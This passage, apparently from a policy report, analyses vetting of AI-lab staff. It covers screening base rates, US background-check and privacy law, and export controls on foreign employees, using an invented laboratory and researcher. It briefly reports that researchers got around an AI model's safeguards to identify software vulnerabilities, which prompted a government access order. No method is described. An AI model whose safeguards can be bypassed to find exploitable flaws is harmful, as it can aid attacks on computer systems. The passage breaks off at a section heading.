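Here p is the base rate, the share of all staff who are guilty; s is the share of guilty people whom the check flags; and f is the share of innocent people whom it flags. In the strict case, p is 0.001, s is 0.8 and f is 0.16, which gives 0.5%. The same arithmetic applies to a background investigation or any other check, although s and f may differ.

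Suppose an AI laboratory has 3,000 staff, three of whom are passing secrets to outsiders. Vetting flags two of the three, and also flags 5% of everyone else over an unexplained payment, a forgotten trip or a cousin in a foreign ministry. These rates are invented, since AI companies don't publish real ones. Vetting would then flag about 150 innocent people and the two guilty ones, so only 1.3% of those flagged would be guilty. Investigators who complete 40 cases a month would need almost four months to investigate them all.

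Catching the third insider would raise the share to only 2%, but cutting the false-flag rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 6%. A company therefore gains more from clear criteria and careful adjudication than from a questionnaire that flags more people.

Investigating the flagged people more deeply also helps. If the investigation confirms one of the two flagged thieves and clears 95% of the innocent, only one thief and seven or eight innocent employees remain flagged. That is a far more manageable number, but the checks have now missed two of the three thieves. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine checks this way but found no serious research on how well it works. It advised agencies that screen by polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

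Repeating the checks multiplies the false flags. If each yearly round flagged a random 5% of the innocent staff, five rounds would flag about 680 people at least once, or 23% of them. In reality, researchers with family abroad or complicated finances would be flagged nearly every year unless the adjudicators recorded why they had cleared them the last time.

Someone who fails a check is more likely to be guilty if the company already had a reason to suspect them. The National Research Council compared the same moderately accurate test in two settings. Among criminal suspects with a 50% chance of guilt, 81% of those who failed would be guilty, compared with 0.4% among employees of whom one in 1,000 was guilty. If a company finds a recorder in a conference room and knows which few people went near it, it will learn far more from checking those people than from screening the whole staff.

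### Deterrence

Vetting may also deter people from stealing, even if it is inaccurate, as long as they think they might get caught. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably helps deter people, and that it also prompts them to admit to violations. It based this on agency reports and indirect scientific evidence, because nobody had measured the deterrent effect directly.

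Herbig's data can't settle the question, since people whom vetting deterred never became cases. It does show that some would-be spies are hard to deter. Thirteen of those who began after 1989 made their first approach through a foreign embassy, even though newspapers had widely reported that the FBI watches the embassies spies are likely to approach. The share of spies whose spying lasted five years or more fell from 37% among those who began before 1980 to 18% among those who began after 1989. Better security may explain part of the fall, but the figures leave out anyone who began in, say, 2008 and was still undetected in 2015, which makes recent careers look shorter than they are.

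Deterrence depends on what employees believe about the checks. The National Research Council pointed out that a test loses much of its effect if everyone knows that nobody fails it. AI researchers build and test classifiers, so they are better placed than most employees to work out how often a check is wrong. Deterrence also requires employees to expect further checks, because a single round of vetting gives them little reason to worry once it is over.

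The checks can do harm if managers trust them too much. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions. An AI company would make the same mistake if it vetted the custodians of its model weights and then stopped requiring two of them to approve any copy of the weights.

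## US employment and privacy law on checking current employees

A US company can usually require its existing staff to undergo vetting. The law mostly controls how the company gets its information and what it owes employees before acting on it, though it also prohibits a few questions. California, where most of the large AI laboratories are based, has stricter rules than the federal government.

### The power to insist

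Employment in nearly every US state is at-will by default, so either side can end it at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The employer can therefore usually change the conditions for keeping a job, for example by requiring anyone who handles model weights to pass a background check. A researcher hired years ago without one has no general right to keep the old terms. But the employer can't use a check as a pretext for discrimination or for punishing a whistleblower, and asking about nationality or citizenship carries separate legal risks.

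Federal and California law both require the employee's written permission for many checks, but the employee has little power to refuse, because the background-check statutes don't forbid the employer to dismiss someone who won't sign. In practice, the requirement mainly ensures that the employee knows about the check.

An employee's contract can make it expensive to dismiss them for refusing vetting. Some senior staff are entitled to severance pay unless the company dismisses them for "cause", and an older definition of cause may not include refusing a new background check. Unvested shares normally lapse when a job ends, but some agreements speed up vesting after a dismissal without cause. A company should read these agreements before it announces a vetting program, because the people with the best terms often have the most sensitive access.

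A union would slow the company down more, because federal labor law generally requires an employer to bargain with a union before changing working conditions. A new check that could lead to dismissals would probably count as a change. AI researchers in the United States rarely have a union. Even without one, most non-managers can legally protest together, so a company that dismissed employees for signing an open letter against vetting would be taking a risk.

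### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The main federal statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Its definition of a consumer report extends beyond credit to information about a person's character, reputation or way of life, if a consumer reporting agency supplies it for a purpose such as employment. Employment purposes include "retention as an employee", so the Act protects current employees as well as applicants.

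A consumer reporting agency is an organization, such as a commercial screening firm, that regularly assembles information about people for others, either for a fee or as a nonprofit cooperative. A company's own security team is not one, so the Act doesn't cover what the team finds in public sources or network logs. But if several AI companies set up a nonprofit to vet staff for all of them, it would probably count as a consumer reporting agency.

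For an incumbent, the process in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* has four steps, and a final notice follows if the company acts on the report:

1. The company tells the employee in writing that it may obtain a report for employment purposes. The document can't contain anything else, except the employee's authorization.
2. The employee authorizes the report in writing.
3. The company certifies to the agency that it has completed these steps, that it will follow the rules on adverse action and that it won't use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
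4. If the company intends to take adverse action based even partly on the report, it first gives the employee a copy and a written description of their rights.
5. If it goes ahead, it sends a final notice. As the privacy blog PogoWasRight explains, this tells the person that they can dispute the report and ask for another free copy within 60 days.

The disclosure must be a separate document, so a company can't put it inside a new security policy. The company can hand it over with other papers, according to CalChamber's *Obtaining Investigative Consumer Reports*, which cites a federal appeals court ruling. The disclosure can come at any time before the company obtains the report, so a carefully worded form could plausibly cover years of repeat checks.

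The requirement to give the employee a copy of the report before taking adverse action causes the most trouble with current employees. Adverse action includes any employment decision that "adversely affects any current or prospective employee". This could include cutting off a researcher's access to model weights, since the researcher may also lose the project they were hired for. A company that cuts off access the same day it reads a worrying report may break the law if it hasn't sent the copy first. The statute sets no minimum wait between sending the copy and acting, but the employee needs enough time to point out a mistake.

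None of this applies when a company removes access that someone doesn't need, because that decision isn't based on a report. This is another reason to remove unnecessary access before vetting starts.

### The exceptions for misconduct and national security

In 2003, Congress loosened the rules for workplace investigations. An employer can now skip the disclosure, the signature and the advance copy if an outside investigator is looking into suspected misconduct at work, or into compliance with the law or with "any preexisting written policies of the employer". The investigation can't be about the employee's creditworthiness, and the employer can share the findings only with its agents, the government and a few others. An employer that then takes adverse action must give the employee a summary of the findings, but it can leave out the investigator's sources.

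Lawyers disagree about how far the exception goes. FindLaw's *Workplace Misconduct Investigations Now Excluded from the Fair Credit Reporting Act* describes it as covering nearly any employer investigation unrelated to credit, while an article on JD Supra, a site that publishes legal commentary, calls it limited and narrow. It is safer to assume that the exception is too narrow for an employer to vet everyone by adopting a written vetting policy and then "investigating compliance" with it. If that were enough, any employer could avoid the disclosure rules for current staff by writing such a policy, and there would have been little point in extending those rules to decisions about retention.

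An investigation of one engineer who may have broken an existing ban on outside work fits the exception much better. Google had such a ban. If it had suspected Linwei Ding of running a company in Shanghai, it could probably have hired investigators without telling him first.

The national security exception covers only US government agencies that obtain reports for their own employment decisions, so a private company cannot use it. A senior official must first find in writing that the usual notice would cause serious harm, such as the destruction of evidence. The agency may then skip only the notice and copy of the report normally required before adverse action, and it must give the person the report afterward with any classified material removed.

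The exception would also be hard for an agency to use on an AI company's behalf. The statute defines a national security investigation as an official inquiry into someone's eligibility for classified information, or into whether such information has been lost or compromised. Model weights at a commercial laboratory are not normally classified.

### California's background-check law

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) follows the federal model but gives employees more protection. The state legislature passed it in 1975 to cover reports based on personal interviews. Since 1998 it has covered information about a person's character that an outside agency obtains "through any means", including a database search. These are the main differences, based on the statute's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

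| | Federal law (FCRA) | California law (ICRAA) |
|---|---|---|
| What the disclosure contains | A statement that the company may obtain a report | Also the purpose, the agency's contact details, the nature and scope of the investigation, and the right to inspect the file |
| When the employee gets a copy | Before adverse action | Within three business days after the company receives the report, if the employee ticked a box to request it |
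| Which investigations are exempt | Suspected misconduct, or compliance with laws and existing written policies | Suspected wrongdoing by the person under investigation |
| What applies to in-house checks | Nothing | A duty to hand over certain public records |

The most important difference is probably when the employee gets a copy. Under federal law, a company that reads something odd in a report can watch the employee for months without telling them, as long as it takes no adverse action. In California, a company that receives a report on a Monday must send it by Thursday to an employee who ticked the box, even if the company has no plans to act.

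A company would be unwise to assume that ICRAA excludes current employees, because of the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Connor v. First Student, Inc.* (2018). One phrase in the act could be read that way. The FindLaw text defines a consumer as someone who "has made application" for employment purposes, which sounds like a job applicant, although it defines employment purposes to include retention. Eileen Connor drove a school bus for a company that First Student acquired in 2007. First Student had an outside agency check the staff's criminal records, driving records, past addresses and past jobs in 2007, 2009 and 2010.

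Connor sued over the 2010 check, arguing that the notice was inadequate and that First Student never got her written authorization. The notice let employees tick a box to get a copy of the report, but said that ticking it would release the company from any claims about the investigation. About 1,200 plaintiffs made the same claims. First Student argued that ICRAA was unconstitutionally vague because it overlapped with the state's credit-reporting law. The court disagreed and held that employers must follow both laws where they overlap. The court did not focus on the words "has made application", but it let the claim go ahead even though Connor was a current employee, checked by new management after it took over.

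An employee who sues individually over a mistake can recover actual damages or $10,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.50*. The $10,000 minimum doesn't apply in class actions. A court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful or grossly negligent. If a faulty form went to all 300 people in the top two tiers of the invented laboratory described earlier, and each sued individually and won, the laboratory would owe at least $3 million plus legal fees.

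ICRAA also makes continuous vetting harder. A California disclosure has to describe the investigation and name the agency conducting it, so relying on one open-ended authorization is riskier than under federal law. A company that changes its screening firm or adds a new kind of search should get a new signed authorization.

The law also bars the agency from reporting most adverse information more than seven years old, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If a researcher had a paid post at a Chinese military university that ended in 2017, an agency writing a report in December 2026 would probably have to omit it, even though a company might reasonably want to know. The law makes an exception for employers that a government regulator explicitly requires to look for older records, but following a voluntary standard such as SL5 wouldn't qualify a company for it.

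If an interviewee makes an allegation, such as a former colleague saying that a researcher boasted about selling code, the agency must also take reasonable steps to confirm it with someone else who has direct knowledge, unless the interviewee is the best possible source. This rule makes reports slower and more expensive, but it protects researchers from colleagues with a grudge.

A company can avoid most of these rules by running the checks itself. According to FindLaw, a company that looks up public records without an outside agency must give the employee a copy within seven days unless the employee has waived the right to one. It can withhold the copy while investigating suspected misconduct, but must always provide it after adverse action. The definition of public records covers arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court actions, tax liens and unpaid judgments. It mostly excludes the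 company registers and news articles that an in-house analyst might use to study a researcher's foreign business ties.

### Criminal and credit records

California's Fair Chance Act, passed in 2017 to protect job applicants, limits how employers use criminal history. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Statement of Reasons for Modifications to Employment Regulations Regarding Criminal History* (2023) records the decision to count some existing employees as applicants. According to the National Law Review, the definition now includes employees whose criminal history an employer reviews "because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice". A company that starts vetting staff it hired without vetting has changed its policy, so it has to follow the same process for a long-serving researcher as for a recruit.

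The company first assesses whether the conviction bears on the specific duties of the employee's job. If it thinks so, it tells the employee and gives them at least five business days to respond, as Fisher Phillips' *New California Background Check Requirements Take Effect October 1* explains. The company must consider any evidence of rehabilitation or mitigating circumstances the employee sends before it makes a final decision. Rating positions in advance helps because the company needs to know what a job involves before it can say why a conviction matters. For someone who can copy model weights, a fraud conviction may be relevant, but a ten-year-old drunk-driving conviction probably isn't.

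During the rulemaking, one commenter asked the council to bar employers from punishing staff over convictions the employer had known about since hiring them. The council declined to add the rule, partly because it thought existing protections already addressed part of the problem. A company can therefore reconsider an old conviction, but only through the full process.

The law makes an exception for employers it requires to run criminal checks. According to JD Supra, an employer doesn't qualify just because some other body has to run one. AI companies that vet researchers by choice don't qualify either.

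Arrest records are more restricted than conviction records. Under ICRAA, an outside agency can report an arrest while the case is pending but must stop once it learns that the case ended without a conviction. Continuous vetting depends heavily on arrest alerts, so a California company needs a way to remove an alert from its files when prosecutors drop the charges. Otherwise, a manager could deny someone a promotion two years later because of that arrest.

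Before requesting an employee's credit report, a California employer must tell the employee which ground in the state's Labor Code permits it, according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1785.20.5*. An AI company could probably find a ground for staff who handle its trade secrets but may struggle to find one for a receptionist, so it can't safely run credit checks on everyone. It may not lose much by leaving most people out, since debt is a poor explanation for recent espionage cases.

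### Privacy rights and automated decisions

California's constitution includes a right to privacy that people can enforce against private employers as well as the government. Courts weigh how serious an intrusion is against the employer's reasons for it, so a company has a stronger case if it limits the most personal questions to the people with the most dangerous access. The federal Constitution mainly restrains the government, and *NASA v. Nelson*, the Supreme Court case on background checks for long-serving laboratory staff, concerned checks the government required.

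California's consumer privacy law gives employees of larger companies some rights to see and correct the personal data their employer holds about them. The law has exceptions, but a company can't assume an in-house file will stay secret just because ICRAA doesn't cover it.

California has separate civil rights rules for software that helps employers decide whom to trust. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) covers any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one. One example it gives is analyzing employee data from third parties, which describes most continuous vetting. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls are exempt if they don't make such decisions. A tool that scores researchers for insider risk and helps managers decide who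 keeps access probably isn't exempt.

Employers can't use such a system if it discriminates on a protected basis, including through a proxy. The California Civil Rights Council defines a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected basis, so frequent calls to relatives abroad could be a proxy for national origin. In a lawsuit, a court can consider whether the company tested the system for bias. An outside vendor that screens employees on the company's behalf can also be liable as an employer.

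The company must keep the system's data and other personnel records for at least four years. These records help an employee who wants to challenge a decision, but a file listing which researchers have debts, secret relationships or relatives in foreign governments would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. It therefore needs almost as much protection as the model weights.

### Medical, genetic and polygraph limits

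A company that copied the government's security questionnaire would run into legal problems with its health questions. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can ask current staff questions likely to reveal a disability only if the questions are job-related and consistent with "business necessity". In practice, the employer usually needs evidence that a particular person's condition affects their ability to do the job safely. Asking every researcher about therapy or psychiatric medication would be very hard to justify. The company can ask about current illegal drug use, but questions about past addiction or prescriptions are much riskier.

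California has its own restrictions on medical and psychological examinations and inquiries, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide by the law firm Seyfarth. Employers can't avoid limits on medical information by using an outside firm, because the FCRA generally allows a consumer reporting agency to include such information in an employment report only if it is relevant and the employee has given specific written consent to its use. Separate rules apply to medical debts.

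The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act generally bars employers from asking for genetic information, which includes family medical history. An interviewer can ask whether a researcher's brother works for a foreign government, but not whether the brother has schizophrenia. Investigators trained in government work may need a different script, because their interviews normally cover family background.

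The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. Government agencies are exempt, which is why the CIA could give Harold Nicholson the routine test that exposed him. A narrow exception applies when a private employer is investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, and reasonably suspects an employee who had access to what went missing. AI companies lose little from the restriction, since it mostly rules out routine screening, for which polygraphs work poorly.

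### Whether Congress should override California

In his April 2026 Senate testimony, Tom Lyons argued that California's rules effectively stop companies from checking their staff for foreign influence. He objected to ICRAA's requirements for disclosure, consent and a copy of the report, because he thinks a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it concerns. He asked Congress to override ICRAA and give companies, particularly in technology, federal authority to run the checks. He also wanted foreign-influence checks to be mandatory for every federal contractor and grant recipient.

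ICRAA restricts these checks but doesn't prevent them. According to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a company that already suspects someone can use an outside investigator without following the usual disclosure and copy rules, although some duties still apply if it takes adverse action. A company that uses its own investigators can avoid most of ICRAA. Even in a routine check, the agency doesn't have to reveal its confidential sources outside a lawsuit, under *Civil Code section 1786.10* (Public.Law). An informant in a Beijing startup would therefore have some protection, though the employee being checked might guess who had talked.

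Lyons has a better point about routine checks that turn up something unexpected. Suppose a company orders reports on 60 weight custodians, none of them under suspicion, and one report describes an undisclosed second job at a Chinese laboratory. ICRAA's exception covers reports that an employer requests because of suspicion, and the company did not suspect this custodian when it requested the report. If the custodian ticked the box, the company has three business days to send them the report. A guilty custodian would learn what the company knows, and perhaps destroy evidence or copy files, before investigators could find out who else was involved.

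A smaller change would deal with this problem. The state could let a company delay the copy for a fixed period when a routine report gives it reason to suspect wrongdoing, as long as the employee gets the copy before any dismissal. California already allows a similar delay for public records that employers obtain during misconduct investigations. In the meantime, a two-person rule would limit what a guilty custodian could do with the weights.

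Just Security proposed two other approaches in July. In one, Congress would override only the procedural requirements of ICRAA and similar state laws, and only for defined sensitive AI jobs. This is much more limited than Lyons's proposal, but its reach would depend heavily on how those jobs are defined. A rule for people who can copy model weights might cover a few dozen employees at a laboratory, while a rule for anyone who uses unreleased models could cover most of its researchers.

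Under the other approach, the government would keep its counterintelligence findings and give the company only a recommendation on access. Intelligence agencies might share more because they wouldn't have to reveal how they learned something. But a federal agency that helped for free probably wouldn't count as a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA. A researcher could then have fewer rights against a secret government recommendation than against a commercial report, even though the recommendation would probably influence the company more. Congress could reduce this difference by requiring the agency to give the researcher a redacted explanation, much as the FCRA already requires after the government's own national security investigations.

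A federal law requiring the checks, as Lyons proposed, could exempt employers from some of California's rules even if it didn't mention ICRAA. The Fair Chance Act has an exception for criminal checks that the law requires an employer to run, and ICRAA's seven-year limit has one for record searches that a regulator explicitly requires. A federal mandate could trigger both exceptions, depending on its wording. Employers would still have to meet ICRAA's requirements for disclosure, consent and a copy of the report unless Congress overrode them separately.

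The best reason to keep the disclosure rights is that reports contain mistakes. In the *Connor* case, the Supreme Court of California explained that written authorization alerts people to their right to see what an agency has gathered, so that they can correct errors and ask for a new investigation. A researcher can often see at once that an investigator has confused them with someone of the same name or mistaken an unpaid conference talk for a job, and the company may have no other way to find out. Most people flagged by a routine check will be innocent, so a rule that kept every report secret would mostly hide reports from people who could help correct them.

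## Export-control rules on access by foreign staff

US export law treats a company's employees differently depending on their immigration status. A US company needs a government license to share some material with an employee on a work visa, however thoroughly it has vetted that employee. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied this approach to two AI models, and Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to both in one evening.

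### When showing someone a file is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, sending technology or source code abroad is an export, and so is releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The second is called a deemed export because the law treats it as an export to that person's country. A conversation or a look at a screen can count as a release. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, BIS justifies the rule by saying that nothing discloses technical know-how more effectively than working side by side.

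A foreign person is anyone who isn't a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder), or a protected refugee or asylee. People on work visas are therefore foreign persons. Congress excluded permanent residents from the definition regardless of nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a green card can read a controlled file without a license, while a Chinese citizen on a work visa may need one.

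A deemed export requires a license only if the company would need one to send the same technology to the person's country. The country that counts can differ under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers and which cover weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR test uses the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR test uses every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident.

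| Researcher | Under the EAR | Under ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of the UK | UK | India and UK |
| Former Chinese citizen who is now only Canadian | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Not a foreign person | Not a foreign person |

The former Chinese citizen faces the tightest restrictions. A company could probably share most EAR technology with her as freely as with any other Canadian, but under ITAR she still counts as Chinese, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China.

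Both sets of rules restrict access rather than employment. The law firm Reed Smith (2023) noted that neither contains hiring requirements, so a company that stops employing foreigners may break discrimination law.

### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

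At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any destination or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a review by the law firm Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

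The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government strengthened its own systems. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic considered the bypass minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. None of these explanations involved misconduct by an Anthropic employee.

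Anthropic's foreign staff regained permission to use Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was meant for the public. On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

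A letter like this overrides a company's access tiers. In the invented laboratory described earlier, 20 of the 60 weight custodians might be on work visas. A similar order about the laboratory's main model would then cut off a third of its custodians that evening, including people it had just spent months vetting, while unvetted citizens kept their access. A company can limit the disruption by adding immigration status to its access list. It could then remove foreign employees' permissions without shutting off the model for all staff. This should be much easier than sorting customers, because an employer already holds its employees' work-authorization records.

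Such orders can also come with little warning from inside the government. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that these letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. He added that companies now know BIS has "tools" it can use if they don't cooperate with the government before a release.

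### What the rules cover now

An employee who can open a file of model weights is probably receiving technology in the legal sense, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Whether the company needs a license depends mainly on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a classification number and identifies the countries for which a license is required.

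In January 2025, the Biden administration extended export controls to some model weights through the AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Harvard Law Review treats the rule as rescinded, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it, which suggests that the text may still be in the regulations. In mid-2026, the government was not enforcing a general license requirement for weights. Kessler expected more rules on advanced models, so a company should check whether this has changed before relying on it.

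Showing source code to a foreign person also counts as a release, but the company needs a license only if the rules require one for that code and that person's country. Since October 2022, US companies have been able to release certain technology and source code for advanced computing and chipmaking to Chinese nationals in the United States without a license, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China*. This exemption covers only some license requirements, so older controls may still apply. The EAR generally doesn't cover published technology, which should include most models whose weights anyone can download.

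Just Security argues that a model's answer can be controlled technology even when the model is not, for example if the answer explains how to make a controlled item. Most employees will never see such an answer. The staff most likely to see one are those who test whether unreleased models will help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, because their job is to draw out this information.

The least settled question is whether merely using a model over the internet counts as an export. Lutnick assumed in his letter that it does. But BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

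The government's best reply may be that users can copy a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review doubts that this reply would succeed in court. The EAR exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the Anthropic order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The legal argument against the controls also helps customers more than it helps research staff, some of whom can access the weights directly.

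### A technology control plan for current staff

Defense contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign researchers under these rules for decades. They use a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may access export-controlled technology and under what conditions. BIS looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An article in Just Security recommends that every advanced AI laboratory have a plan if its foreign staff might access controlled information.

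A company that writes its first export-control plan after hiring its researchers may already have made some of the exports the plan is meant to control. If an engineer on a visa read a controlled design in 2023 without a required license, a license issued now would cover only future access. The company would have to decide whether to report the earlier release to the government.

An invented researcher, Wen, illustrates the rest of the process. She is a Chinese citizen on a work visa who has worked at an AI laboratory for four years. She has never held another citizenship or permanent residency, so both sets of rules treat her as Chinese. She spends most of her time training a model on an equipment manufacturer's unpublished designs for fermenters. One day a week, she tests whether unreleased models could help someone build a biological weapon.

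#### Screening

The laboratory first confirms Wen's immigration status and checks her name against government lists of restricted people and organizations. Just Security considers this enough for most staff, but recommends a closer review of anyone who uses unreleased models or runs weapons tests. That review covers "substantive contacts" with certain countries, a term from eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*. That ITAR section governs foreign companies that receive American defense material, so a US laboratory can use it only as a model.

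Nationality alone doesn't bar anyone from access. But for the most restricted countries, including China, the regulation presumes that an employee with substantive contacts might divert what they learn. These contacts include regular travel to the country, a home or business relationship there, a salary from it, and recent or continuing contact with its nationals.

Wen flies home every winter and phones her parents each Sunday. Under a literal reading of the list, both count as substantive contact, and so would the family life of nearly every Chinese citizen abroad. A laboratory that applied the list mechanically would in effect ban Chinese staff. The DDTC, the State Department office that runs ITAR, calls substantive contact a discretionary standard, which leaves room for judgment. The laboratory could reasonably give little weight to calls to retired parents and a lot to a paid post at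 a military university. It should write down these weightings before it reviews anyone, so that two reviewers don't treat the same phone calls differently.

#### Logging

In most industries, an access log records who opened which file. This isn't enough for Wen, because a model can produce controlled information that was in no file she opened. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees type into internal models and what the models answer. These logs deter misuse and help the laboratory reconstruct a violation, but they can't prevent one, because Wen may have read an answer by the time it is logged. The laboratory therefore has to decide in advance who may do work that is likely to produce controlled answers.

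#### The license and the wait

Suppose the fermenter designs need a Commerce license for China because the equipment could also produce biological weapons. BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) limits each application to one person, and BIS returns any that name several. The laboratory sends copies of Wen's passport, visa and work permit, along with its technology control plan. It also sends a resume covering her degrees, jobs, research and any military service, with every gap explained. It must describe what she will do with the technology and identify that technology by its number on the Commerce Control List. Fermenter designs have a number, but this part of the application would be much harder to complete for a general-purpose model, because nobody can predict its next answer.

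BIS took 62 days on average to process a license in 2025. Its annual report calls this expeditious and compares it with a legal benchmark of 90 days. A critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) points out that the average was 38 days in 2023 and blames delays partly on the Commerce Department's loss of about 20% of its staff. Both averages cover all kinds of licenses, so Wen's wait could be quite different.

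The laboratory must keep Wen away from the designs while the application is pending. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in *Deemed Exports and Hiring of Foreign Nationals*, advises employers to apply for the license when they start the visa petition, so that more of the wait passes before the person needs access. It is four years too late to do that for Wen, so she hands her main project to a colleague for two months or more and works on something that involves no controlled technology. If 40 colleagues are in the same position, the laboratory must file 40 more applications and reassign all 40 people at once.

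The Anthropic order could have been disruptive if it had lasted, because Lutnick required individually validated licenses. At the 2025 average processing time, decisions on applications filed the following Monday would have come in mid-August.

Wen has a fair chance of approval. BIS's policy is to approve a deemed export if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. She then certifies in writing that she understands the limits, and the laboratory reports every year on her job and immigration status. The license lasts only as long as her right to work in the United States. It also covers a particular technology and use, so a move to another controlled project may require a new application, which is inconvenient for AI researchers because they move between teams. If she gets a green card, she no longer needs the license.

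#### The work she has to give up

Keeping Wen on the weapons tests is harder. Some of the models' answers might be ITAR technical data, and the laboratory can't always know before it asks the question. DDTC's *Licensing of Foreign Persons Employed by a U.S. Person* (2012) describes the form a US employer can use to apply to the State Department for a foreign employee's access. But the policy of denial makes an application for Wen close to pointless, so the laboratory takes her off the tests. Just Security recommends this narrow kind of exclusion, which would let her keep using the models for ordinary research.

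If Wen had become a permanent resident of Canada before she moved, the EAR would treat her as Canadian, and she might not need a license for the fermenter designs. Under ITAR she would still count as Chinese and would still lose access to the tests.

### Barring foreign staff or reviewing them individually

Before the Anthropic order, administration officials considered barring foreign employees from advanced models, according to Just Security, which cites The Information. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order on AI.

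The best argument for a bar is that individual review might not work. A company can't search intelligence files, and a researcher who passes every check can come under pressure later if a foreign government threatens their family. A bar also takes effect at once, whereas reviewing hundreds of people takes months. If a new model can find serious flaws in the software that runs a country's power grid, officials may feel they can't wait. Some observers thought Anthropic had invited this reaction. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

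Nationality is a crude way to identify people who pose a risk. The June order treated a British engineer and a Russian one alike. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the Trump administration, found this hard to reconcile with the administration's support for selling advanced chips to China. A bar on foreign persons also does not address risks from citizens or permanent residents.

Barring foreign staff could spread the knowledge the rule was meant to protect. American AI laboratories depend heavily on researchers from abroad, and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, predicted that the order would convince many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. They would take what they remember with them, and China already recruits such researchers. Marcus offered no numbers, and the controls ended too soon to test his prediction.

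On balance, individual review is the better standing policy for most jobs, because a mistake about someone who only uses an unreleased model does limited damage and the company can correct it. For the few people who can copy weights, nationality and foreign contacts are poor predictors of who will steal them, but a two-person rule protects against thieves of any nationality. A bar on foreign staff is easier to defend as a short emergency measure for one dangerous model, if the government says what would end it. In his first letter, Lutnick said only that the license requirement would last "until further notice".

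## Discrimination by nationality, citizenship and ancestry

While Howard Lutnick's order was in force in June 2026, Anthropic had a legal duty to keep its foreign employees away from two of its models. A company that excludes foreign staff without such a duty may break up to three federal laws. Employers tend to confuse these laws because each relates to foreignness, but they protect different people against different decisions.

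### Three laws that employers confuse

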